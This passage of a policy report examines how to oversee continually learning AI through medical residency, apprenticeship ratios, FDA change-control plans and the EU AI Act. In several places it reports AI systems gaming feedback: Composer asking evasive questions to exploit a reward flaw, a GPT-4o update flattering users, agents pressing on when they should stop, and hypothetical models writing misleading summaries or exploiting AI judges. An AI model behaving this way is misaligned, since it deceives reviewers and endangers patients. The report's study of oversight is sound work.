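|---|---|---|
| A physician checks each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews decisions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later | Less review | A physician checks a weekly sample |

Doctronic's trial has moved slowly. In June 2026, Utah's page on the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still listed the trial in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. Nolla's AI was already prescribing for some patients when KSL reported on it in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

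Nolla's first two stages resemble direct supervision and oversight in a residency. Indirect supervision is harder to copy, because the AI would have to recognise when it needed a physician. A system that keeps learning could start asking for help too often or too rarely. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky work, and many of the agents in the drift experiments became more willing to go ahead when they should have stopped.

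The state and company have publicised thresholds based on numbers of patients. Surgical training is adding entrustment decisions to its case numbers because case numbers alone don't show enough about skill, and patient numbers have the same weakness. A physician who had corrected 30 of the first 100 prescriptions would have a strong reason to keep checking each one before approving it. How far 100 error-free prescriptions would justify less supervision is a separate, statistical question.

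A resident's attending is responsible for the patient, whereas the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and running its service and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This liability gives Nolla a financial reason to be careful, but it could leave the reviewing physician with less personal reason to question a prescription than an attending has in the operating room.

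### Does the acne system learn between stages?

The public evidence does not establish whether Nolla's AI learns between stages, and the stages do not require it to. Physicians could reasonably check a frozen model less often after 500 patients, because they would have seen the same system's decisions for all of them. A resident, by contrast, gets more freedom because the resident has improved.

The agreement lasts 12 months and binds Nolla to the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, which can change only with written approval signed by all parties. If the proposal describes a fixed model, Nolla would need those signatures before retraining it on physicians' decisions. If the proposal allows retraining, the AI that treats the 501st patient may differ from the one that physicians checked at the start.

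An AI retrained on physicians' approvals might also learn to write case summaries that hurried physicians accept, for instance by leaving out a detail that would make them hesitate. The withdrawn GPT-4o update learned to please users in a similar way. Physicians would then reject fewer prescriptions, and the company could mistake this for progress. Reviewers could guard against misleading summaries by examining the patient's own answers and photographs before seeing the AI's recommendation.

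A weekly sample suits a fixed system better than one that changes quickly. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, about 34 versions would treat patients in a week. A physician who checked 50 prescriptions would see only one or two from each version. A bad update on Monday could also affect a whole week's patients before anyone read any of its prescriptions. Such a system should go back to closer supervision after each significant update, at least for tasks the update might have affected.

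### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some officials are considering whether to license AI systems much as states license doctors. In a set of slides, the State of Utah asks outside experts to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals and lists four ways to oversee clinical AI. One, modelled on a physician's licence, has three parts: training evaluated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by Utah's Division of Professional Licensing. The other three are physician oversight, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life, including for drift.

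The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative David Schweikert, would also let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs, without requiring a residency. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, explains that the prescribing would be subject to federal safeguards and that state law would have to authorise the technology to prescribe the drug in question. The firm adds that Utah's decision to act alone may conflict with a federal order meant to prevent a patchwork of state AI rules.

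In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the first pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose, and make sure the drug still works. Without such a check, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. It wanted the pilot stopped, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

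The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that officials defended their vetting of each company's safety plan and said they consult practising specialists, public health experts and regulators. Doctronic pointed out that physicians were overseeing every prescription in the first phase. That addresses the board's concern for now, but the pilot is meant to reduce this oversight later, when the board's argument will matter most. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considered the staged review a meaningful safeguard but also discussed the pilot's drawbacks.

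In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board with an objection that extends to the idea of licensing AI. It argued that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a professional's ethical duties, and that terms such as "AI doctor" may lead patients to think otherwise. It also argued that licensed clinicians remain liable for their mistakes, while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

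Nolla's agreement partly addresses the last point, since the company cannot disclaim liability. But besides identifying whom to sue, a medical licence gives doctors a personal reason to be careful, because they could lose it. Software does not respond to that threat, but a state could put the same pressure on the company by making the licence revocable for every copy of the system at once. This would be a stronger penalty than suspending one doctor, though harder to use if thousands of patients had come to rely on the service.

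A digital residency for an AI that keeps learning would have to continue after graduation, just as a learning car's final permit would need regular renewal. Regulators could combine Utah's options, using a residency to decide which tasks the system may start doing and drift monitoring to decide whether it may continue. The American Board of Surgery's modesty about its own certificate would also be worth copying. A state could license an AI for acne treatment in general, and each clinic could decide which patients the AI may treat and how closely a physician should supervise it.

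## Apprenticeship rules

Apprentice electricians learn a dangerous job by doing it under supervision, and American rules limit how many apprentices each qualified worker may supervise. Having enough supervisors is harder for AI developers, because one model can run as thousands of copies while the number of people able to check its work stays small.

### The American standards

A registered apprenticeship in the United States is a paid job with training that meets federal standards. The US Department of Labor's Office of Apprenticeship or a recognised state agency approves each training programme. A sponsor runs the programme, and may be one employer, a group of employers, or a committee with equal numbers of employer and union representatives. A journeyworker is a worker who has mastered the trade.

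The standards are in Part 29 of the federal labour regulations, *Labor Standards for the Registration of Apprenticeship Programs*. The main ones, taken from the government's online text (eCFR), are as follows:

| Element | Federal standard |
|---|---|
| Occupation | Must normally take at least 2,000 hours to learn on the job |
| Instruction | 144 hours a year recommended, in a classroom or by self-study |
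| Written agreement | Sets out the tasks, hours, training and pay, with signatures from the apprentice and the sponsor or employer |
| Probation | At most a quarter of the programme or one year, whichever is shorter |
| Wages | Rise on a fixed schedule as the apprentice's skill grows |
| Supervision | A specific numerical ratio of apprentices to journeyworkers |
| Completion | A certificate from the agency that registered the programme |

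The U.S. Department of Labor proposed a broad rewrite of its apprenticeship rules in January 2024 but abandoned it that December (*Withdrawal of Proposed Rule*, 2025). A new rule that takes effect in January 2027 mainly concerns equal opportunity.

Electricians' programmes usually last four or five years. For a four-year programme, the recommended amount of instruction is 576 hours, and probation can last up to a year. During probation, either side can cancel the agreement without giving a reason. Afterwards, the apprentice can still leave at will, but the sponsor needs good cause to cancel and has to give the apprentice a chance to improve.

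Sponsors can measure progress in three ways. On the time-based route, the apprentice works a set total of at least 2,000 hours, divided among the main tasks of the trade. On the competency-based route, the apprentice finishes after demonstrating each required skill, through written and practical tests where appropriate. The hybrid route combines a minimum number of hours with tests.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Training Approaches* (2026) made it easier to finish an apprenticeship quickly. It dropped earlier guidance that competency-based apprentices had to be registered for 12 months, and that every apprentice had to spend at least six months with the sponsor before getting a certificate. The Department said the regulation contained neither requirement, though it advised agencies to examine very quick completions carefully.

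Competency-based training suits AI systems better than counting hours does. A thousand copies of a model could log 2,000 hours of work in two hours, and if they all did the same easy job, the total would show almost nothing about their skill.

### Who decides that an apprentice is ready?

Under the American rules, the sponsor that trains an apprentice also certifies that the apprentice has finished. The agency issues the certificate based on the sponsor's documents. The Department encourages sponsors to hold a final assessment but does not require one. An electrician may have to pass an outside examination later to get a licence. Connecticut, for example, requires a state examination as well as training for a journeyperson's licence.

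German apprenticeships include an outside examination. The local chamber of commerce or crafts appoints a board of employers, employees and vocational teachers to examine the apprentice, so a firm can't pass an apprentice it has trained badly.

England used to rely on something similar, called end-point assessment, which Skills England, the government's skills agency, defines as an independent assessment at the end of training. The country is replacing it one occupation at a time. Under the *Requirements and guidance for apprenticeship assessment*, assessment can take place during the apprenticeship, and training providers can mark some of it while separate awarding organisations remain responsible for quality. FE News' *Skills England Publishes Operational Rulebook for Reformed Apprenticeship Assessment* says the old plans stay in use until new ones replace them. Marsh (2025), in *Understanding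 the apprenticeship assessment reforms and what they mean for you*, says outside regulation will continue.

The English reform should reduce duplication, and a supervisor who has watched someone work for two years knows things that an examiner can't learn in a day. But a provider that assesses its own apprentices has a reason to mark them generously, so *Regulatory framework for apprenticeship assessment analysis and decisions*, from England's qualifications regulator, Ofqual, includes new guidance on conflicts of interest.

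AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they test their own models. Cursor, for example, trains Composer, writes CursorBench and decides whether each new version is good enough to release. A German-style final examination would add independence, but a model that keeps learning has no end of training at which to take one. The English arrangement fits better, provided an outside body chooses some of the tests and marks a sample itself.

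### How many apprentices can one electrician supervise?

Part 29 requires every programme to have a ratio of apprentices to journeyworkers but does not specify a number. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Guidelines for Reviewing Apprentice to Journeyworker Ratio Requests* (2021) provides a standard for states where the federal office runs the system. Under it, the office should allow more than one apprentice per journeyworker only if the sponsor shows that this poses little or no risk to anyone's safety.

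The guidelines are strictest in industries with more than five deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, averaged over three years. In 2021 these were construction, transport and warehousing, mining and drilling, and farming, forestry and fishing. To justify extra apprentices there, a sponsor can submit injury logs, insurance records and details of its safety training. The office can withdraw permission if the safety record gets worse.

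States can be stricter. The State of Connecticut's *Journeyperson to Apprentice Hiring Ratio Chart*, which covers all trades, allows one apprentice for each of the first three licensed workers, then requires three more licensed workers for every further apprentice. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Apprenticeship ratios* gives a similar rule for construction and hazardous jobs, but the stricter requirement starts with the second apprentice.

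| Rule | Qualified workers for 3 apprentices | Qualified workers for 10 apprentices |
|---|---|---|
| Federal default | 3 | 10 |
| Connecticut | 3 | 24 |
| Minnesota, construction | 7 | 28 |

Safety alone is unlikely to explain these differences, since an electric shock is no more dangerous in Minnesota than elsewhere. Critics argue that such rules protect people already in the trade, because fewer apprentices go on to compete with them and an employer that can't hire a cheap learner has to hire a qualified worker instead.

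Connecticut's chart gives this objection some support. Eight firms with three licensed electricians each could employ 24 apprentices between them. If they merged, the new company would have the same 24 electricians but could employ only ten apprentices. It is hard to see how the merger would make an eleventh apprentice unsafe. Small firms may need more generous treatment to train anyone at all, but that is an economic reason, not a safety one.

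Unions and employers can also agree on stricter ratios than the federal default, and the union's existing members have an interest in the result. But they work beside the apprentices, and a beginner's mistake puts them in danger too. Minnesota Statutes give direct supervision, safety and instruction as the purposes of the state's ratio, and these are real needs even if the exact number is partly a result of bargaining.

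The case for setting some ratio of apprentices to journeyworkers is much stronger than the case for any particular ratio. The federal guidelines rest mostly on the reasonable idea that a beginner near a live cable needs an expert close by. The death rates they use show which industries are dangerous, but not whether accidents increase when a journeyworker takes on a second apprentice. A proper test would compare similar firms with different ratios and account for the possibility that careful employers choose to have fewer apprentices per journeyworker.

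### What completion rates show

The Department also uses completion rates to judge whether a programme trains and supervises people properly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates* (2026) defines the rate as

x / (y − z),

where y is the number of apprentices due to finish in a given year, z is the number who left during probation, and x is the number who finished no more than a year late. If 100 people start, 20 leave during probation and 48 finish on time, the official rate is 60 percent, although fewer than half of those who started became qualified.

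Many apprentices do not finish. Social Finance's *Reaching one million active apprentices starts with retention and investments* found that 46.8 percent of the roughly 167,000 Americans who started in 2017 completed their programme within six years. In Australia, 58.2 percent of trade apprentices who started in 2018 completed theirs, according to NCVER's *Trade completion rates strengthen; non-trade results soften* (2025). FE Week's *Apprenticeship achievement rate falls just short of 67 target* reported that England's achievement rate for 2024–25 was just short of a 67 percent target. The three countries count different groups in different ways, so the figures don't show which has the best system.

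Completion rates are also a poor measure of supervision. Social Finance points out that the federal database does not record why apprentices leave. Some may leave because of a careless supervisor and others for a better job. A sponsor could also raise its completion rate by passing everyone, which would make the programme worse.

### Approval of the training programme

Apprenticeship rules cover the training programme as well as the apprentice, whereas a driving licence covers only the driver, not the driving school. Surgical residency also covers the programme, through accreditation, but apprenticeship rules are unusually explicit about what happens when a programme changes or fails.

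A new programme gets provisional approval for one year. The agency reviews it after that year, again once the first group of apprentices has had time to finish, and then at least every five years. The sponsor must submit any change to the programme, and the agency has 90 days to decide on it. Decisions on new programmes should be quicker, since the U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcement of Shot Clock* (2026) promises them within 30 days of a complete application.

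An agency can remove a programme's registration if the sponsor fails to provide the promised training or pay rises, or if very few apprentices finish over several years. Under eCFR's *Deregistration of a registered program*, the agency names the fault and gives the sponsor 30 days to correct it, with a possible extension of another 30. If the sponsor doesn't correct it, they have 15 days to ask for a hearing. When a programme loses its registration, all its apprentices lose theirs, although they can try to transfer to another programme.

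The same approach could catch faults in an AI system's training that tests of single versions miss. Composer learned to ask evasive questions because of a flaw in Cursor's reward formula. An inspector who tested only one version might have seen just a slightly hesitant model. Examining the reward formula and the records of how Composer's behaviour was changing as well would have given the inspector a better chance of finding the cause and preventing the same fault in later versions.

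The timetable would need to be much shorter, however. Cursor could release 432 versions of Composer on its five-hour cycle while an agency spent 90 days considering one change to the training. The slow procedure for removing a programme protects apprentices, who could lose years of progress if an official acted rashly. An AI system has no claim to that protection, so a regulator could order a developer to stop the learning immediately and then hold the hearing. Customers could keep using the last approved version in the meantime.

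Apprenticeship also makes clear who is accountable. The sponsor signs up to the programme, provides qualified trainers and safe equipment, keeps the records, and answers to the agency. With a learning AI system, one company may build the model while a customer's staff correct it. If the system picks up a dangerous habit, each can blame the other. A regulator could require one of them to act as the sponsor, with the duty to supervise the learning and the power to stop it.

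### An AI agent with a level for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, proposes an AI agent that learns a professional's way of working and gains independence one skill at a time, much as a surgical resident does through entrustment decisions. The agent has four possible levels for each skill.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
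|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Study how people work, without producing anything | Discusses the agent's conclusions with it |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for real use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Do the work alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

For example, such an agent at an electrical contractor might schedule visits on its own, prepare price quotes for a manager to approve, and draw wiring plans only as practice.

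The agent cannot promote itself. To move from observing to the sandbox, it needs only a person's permission after a set number of sessions. Each later promotion depends on its correction rate, ρ, the share of its work that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja calculate ρ for successive batches of N pieces of work and set these conditions:

1. The agent must be improving, so ρ has to be lower than it was three batches earlier.
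2. ρ must be at or below a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, a set share of the batch must reach the required score.
4. A person must authorise the promotion, and the system must record it.

Demotion is easier than promotion. The system lowers a skill's level automatically if the correction rate rises above a second limit, or if the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar requests becomes too high. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. This difference is sensible because an unnecessary demotion takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a late one could let serious mistakes through.

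Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections would never be promoted, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving would also meet the condition nearly half the time by chance. Promotion therefore has to depend mainly on the second condition, which needs large batches. In a batch of 50 pieces of work, for example, a 2 percent limit allows one correction, and an agent with a true error rate of 5 percent would still meet that limit in about 28 percent of batches.

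A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring reviewers, including by occasionally giving them work with known errors. The problem is worst at the autonomous level, where people look only at exceptions, so an unnoticed error counts as a success and does nothing to trigger a demotion. For the correction rate to mean anything, an organisation would need to keep checking a random sample of finished work.

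Weber and Taneja do not say that someone other than the reviewer must authorise a promotion. A busy reviewer has a motive to promote the agent to avoid having to check its work. Human apprenticeships have some protection against this because the certificate goes through an outside agency.

### How corrections become lessons

When a person corrects the agent, the system saves the rejected version and the better one as a pair. The agent looks up relevant pairs before doing similar work, so a correction can affect its behaviour within hours. The pairs are stored in memory and belong to one organisation. In this first phase of learning, people can read what the agent has learned and reverse it fairly easily.

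In the second phase, the developer can train the model's weights on the pairs once enough have accumulated. A quality test should block any update that makes the scores worse. Weber and Taneja leave the question of how many pairs are enough to later work.

According to the apprenticeship rules, every update is traceable to a person's correction or decision. But the system also creates pairs automatically. It writes several drafts, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the top draft is paired with a lower-ranked one. Each automatic pair has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with 1 for a human correction. If the scorer scores confident answers higher, hundreds of automatic pairs could outweigh the few in which a person asked for more caution. A company that wanted to keep people in charge could leave the automatic pairs out of the second phase.

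Training the weights also makes it harder to assign each skill its own level. A resident who practises hernia repairs is unlikely to get worse at removing gallbladders, but an AI model is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one thing damages what it learned before. After an update meant to improve price quotes, the contractor's agent might schedule visits less reliably. Every skill would need a new test after each change to the weights, and any skill that hasn't been retested should go back at least to the draft level.

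### What Weber and Taneja tested

Weber and Taneja ran a small experiment in which a Qwen model answered 40 to 60 requests under each condition, with advice based on one expert's published material. A Gemma model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including how well they matched the expert's method, how practical they were, and whether they stayed within safe limits.

The average score was 0.717 with simple access to the material. It rose to 0.957 after the researchers turned the material into structured descriptions of the expert's method and style. Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because two of the six scores measured how closely the answers matched that method and style.

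The researchers then changed the topic of the requests. The average score fell only to 0.930, but the score for practical advice fell to 0.770. That drop would have been easy to miss in the average, which is a good reason to score qualities separately. They then had the system combine several drafts when their strengths differed, which raised the score for practical advice to 0.905 and the average back to 0.957.

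Weber and Taneja report no margins of error, and no person checked the scores. More importantly, they did not test the apprenticeship itself. No agent earned a promotion, lost a level or learned from a series of human corrections. The experiment supports the claim that a system can notice a change in its work and switch methods, but it is still unknown whether the promotion rules would keep a learning agent safe.

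### A ratio for thousands of copies

An apprentice electrician can work in only one place at a time, so a limit on apprentices also limits how much beginner's work a journeyworker has to watch. With an AI system, it is unclear whether to count each copy as an apprentice or the whole model as one. Under the federal default, a company with 5,000 copies would need 5,000 supervisors if each copy counted, which would make the system pointless. If the model counted as one apprentice, a single supervisor would be enough for any number of copies, so the rule would give no protection.

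A more useful ratio would compare the amount of work with the time people have to check it:

reviewers needed = (pieces of work a day × share checked × minutes per check) / minutes each reviewer can spend checking a day.

Suppose each of the 5,000 copies finishes 20 pieces of work a day, a careful check takes three minutes, and a reviewer can check for six hours a day before losing concentration. The company would need about 833 reviewers to check everything, or nine to check 1 percent. If it had 20 reviewers and they had to approve every piece, it could run only 120 copies. A regulator could therefore limit the number of copies of a new system by requiring full review until the system's record justifies less checking.

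A random sample of work from identical copies provides evidence about all of them, whereas a supervisor learns little about one human apprentice by watching another. Sampling is much less effective at catching rare faults. If one piece of work in 1,000 is dangerous, the company's 100,000 pieces a day include about 100 dangerous ones. A 1 percent sample would contain none of them on 37 percent of days, and on other days a reviewer might overlook the one or two it did contain.

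Shared learning also makes each reviewer more influential. A reviewer who approves a bad shortcut could teach it to 5,000 copies by the next update, while a journeyworker with a bad habit passes it on to an apprentice or two. For a system that learns centrally, the company could require two people to agree on a correction before the model trains on it, and count the extra time in the ratio.

Copies that learn separately are more like real apprentices. In Weber and Taneja's design, each organisation's corrections stay with that organisation, so an agent's good performance at one is weak evidence about a copy with different memories at another. Each copy would need its own record and reviewer.

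The federal approach to ratios would still be useful in either case. A company could begin by checking every piece of work, then ask to check less based on its safety record, with stricter limits for dangerous tasks such as changing a live database. If the record got worse or the model changed substantially, the company would have to return to the earlier level of checking, and run fewer copies if it did not have enough reviewers.

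## Medical-device rules that approve changes in advance

In the US, makers of medical software used to need approval for each important change. Since the end of 2022, the law has let a manufacturer describe future changes, and the tests each must pass, when it applies to sell a device. It can later make those changes without applying again.

### Approval of a single version

In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, and most such software needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective. Many others need clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo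 classification. In each case, the FDA reviews one version of the device, and the company generally has to file again if a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025 and took an average of 150 days to clear each one, according to the consultancy Innolitics. That is too long to wait for every update to a system that keeps learning.

Manufacturers locked their models instead. In December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that AI devices on the market could not adapt or change over time. A locked model can't pick up errors from new data, but it can still become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. The FDA may not find out about the decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, points out that a gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the agency's database of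 adverse events misses it.

### The law on change plans

Under U.S. law, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer then needs no new filing for a change that is consistent with the plan. The FDA suggested this approach in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

The device has to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a device that falls short on the promise that it will improve as it learns. A company seeking clearance for a new device has to compare it with the version of an older device that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version the manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last without the FDA having examined the changes in between.

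The FDA's current advice to manufacturers is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains them in detail. The wrist software in the table is an invented example.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Software that finds broken wrists on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, the expected performance and how often updates will come | Retrain once a year on new X-rays, and support a second brand of X-ray machine |
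| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will hear about the change | Test on 1,000 X-rays that played no part in training, and require the software to find 95 percent of fractures |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Fine fractures may look fainter on the second brand, so test those images separately |

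The FDA wants a plan to cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device has to keep its intended use, so the wrist software could not learn to find tumours under its plan. Changing the plan usually requires a new filing. If a company departs from its plan, its product generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

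These recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers have complained about them. According to BioWorld, the Advanced Medical Technology Association called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for change plans.

Another weakness is that a company could keep retraining until a model passed. Training is partly random, so the same retraining method can produce a good model one day and a worse one the next. The FDA recommends that a company record a failed update and not release it, but *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither US nor EU rules explicitly require information on how often the method fails. If each inadequate model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

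### An update to Fibresolve

Imvaria's Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. The disease is hard to distinguish from some 200 related ones, and doctors may need a risky surgical biopsy to be sure. In 2024 the FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans, together with a change plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, describe the plan and an update that the company made under it.

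The update added a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is incomplete, the original model still decides alone. The new version had to pass three tests, using patients whose data had played no part in training:

1. It had to find more than 30 percent of the patients with the disease, a measure called sensitivity.
2. It had to give the correct answer for more than 80 percent of the patients without the disease, a measure called specificity.
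3. The evidence had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure, compared with the first version.

Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0 percent | 44.6 percent | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6 percent | 88.0 percent | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

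Version 2 was right about three more patients with the disease and three more without it. That improvement could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the update was not much worse, which the results provide.

Comparing every update with the first version prevents small losses from adding up, a buildup that Cursor's release gate might miss. But a 10-point margin is generous. An update that lowered the true sensitivity by 8 points would miss about a fifth of the patients whom version 1 finds, and it could still pass if the test included enough patients.

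Imvaria also can't reuse the same 300 patients forever. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a set of test cases stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. If Imvaria tested several future versions on these patients and kept the best, it would partly be choosing the version that happened to suit them. New cases are hard to obtain, because surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 percent of these patients to help establish the diagnosis.

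Fibresolve does not learn from the patients it helps to diagnose. Its developers designed one change, trained the new model on data from the same patient group as version 1, and tested the result. Under the plan, they didn't need a new filing, but the plan didn't have to control a system that was changing in use.

### Automatic and local changes

The FDA's guidance allows for software that updates itself, which the agency calls continuous learning. A plan has to specify whether software or people will carry out each change, and how often. The agency says it will consider automatic changes case by case and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them, but it does not explain how tight those boundaries must be.

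A plan must also specify whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. If copies will adapt to particular hospitals or patients, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify the differences.

Testing copies that learn locally would be difficult. A hospital with 40 confirmed cases of pulmonary fibrosis could measure a sensitivity of 41 percent only to within about 15 percentage points either way. Comparing its copy with the original on the same patients would be more precise, but only while the two agreed about most patients, and local learning is meant to make the copies differ from the original.

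### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). Innolitics counted 30 plans among the 295 devices cleared in 2025, about 10 percent, so use of the plans may be growing.

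The researchers also found that the public information about 72 percent of the plans covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. The information about the rest lacked at least one of these, so a hospital would have trouble finding out what it had agreed to when it bought a device that could change.

None of these counts identifies a device that learns continuously from patients. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and devices on the market are generally locked. Even a change within an approved plan goes through controlled testing first. The FDA's provisions for continuous learning therefore seem largely untried.

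### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules specifically for high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that helps employers choose staff. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification".

Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* adds that an outside company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that retrained a device in a way the original provider had not planned could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

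*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the American and European procedures as very similar, since both let a system adapt within limits that the manufacturer documented in advance. However, the EU AI Act is vaguer than the American rules, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider that wrote only "regular retraining on new data" could claim permission for almost any change.

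Europe's separate law on medical devices does not yet include change plans. A proposed reform would add them, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that they will help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative AI devices.

Article 15 of the AI Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. The provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible. For example, if a hospital scans only the patients its software flags, the software can learn from healthy patients it flagged by mistake but not from sick patients it missed. The hospital could reduce this bias by also scanning a random sample of unflagged patients.

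The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### When a changed model counts as new

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original developer does the further training, the Commission considers the result the same model, however much it has changed, and the developer's legal duties continue.

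The computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. Researchers have compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, which takes far less than a third of the original computation. A threshold based on drift would be more likely to catch such a change.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. A company that updated its model every five hours could therefore choose its own threshold, although outsiders could read and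 criticise it.

### Open-ended work has no answer key

Fibresolve's developers could describe their change in a sentence, and they already had a diagnosis for every test patient. But nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose agent will learn from a million users, and most of its work has no single correct answer. Even a summary of a doctor's appointment can be good or bad in many ways.

Clinicians can judge such summaries, but not quickly enough to keep up with the volume. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week. Developers therefore use other AI models as judges, but these often miss serious errors. Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In a separate evaluation of advice on children's care, judges passed 89 to 100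 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

A system that learns from a judge's scores can learn to exploit those blind spots. For example, it might stop recording that a patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns, without lowering its scores. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to an AI judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

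They recommend that independent assessors compare each changed system with the version it would replace, on cases that nobody used in development. The developer should also decide in advance what results would trigger a rollback.

The FDA has begun to consider these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify, followed by regular retesting and clinicians' reviews of samples. Change plans are one option for managing updates. But many devices run on another company's model, and that company may make changes that the device maker's plan doesn't list.

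The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) supports doing so, arguing that a pre-release study measures only one version on one group of patients. Innolitics helps companies get devices authorised, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but its argument applies especially well to a system that keeps learning.

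Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the more basic objection that the discussion paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should determine the pass marks, even though it accepts that these devices give varied answers and may change continuously. Closer monitoring can't solve this, because the people doing it also need to know what counts as a failure.

### The case for approving changes in advance

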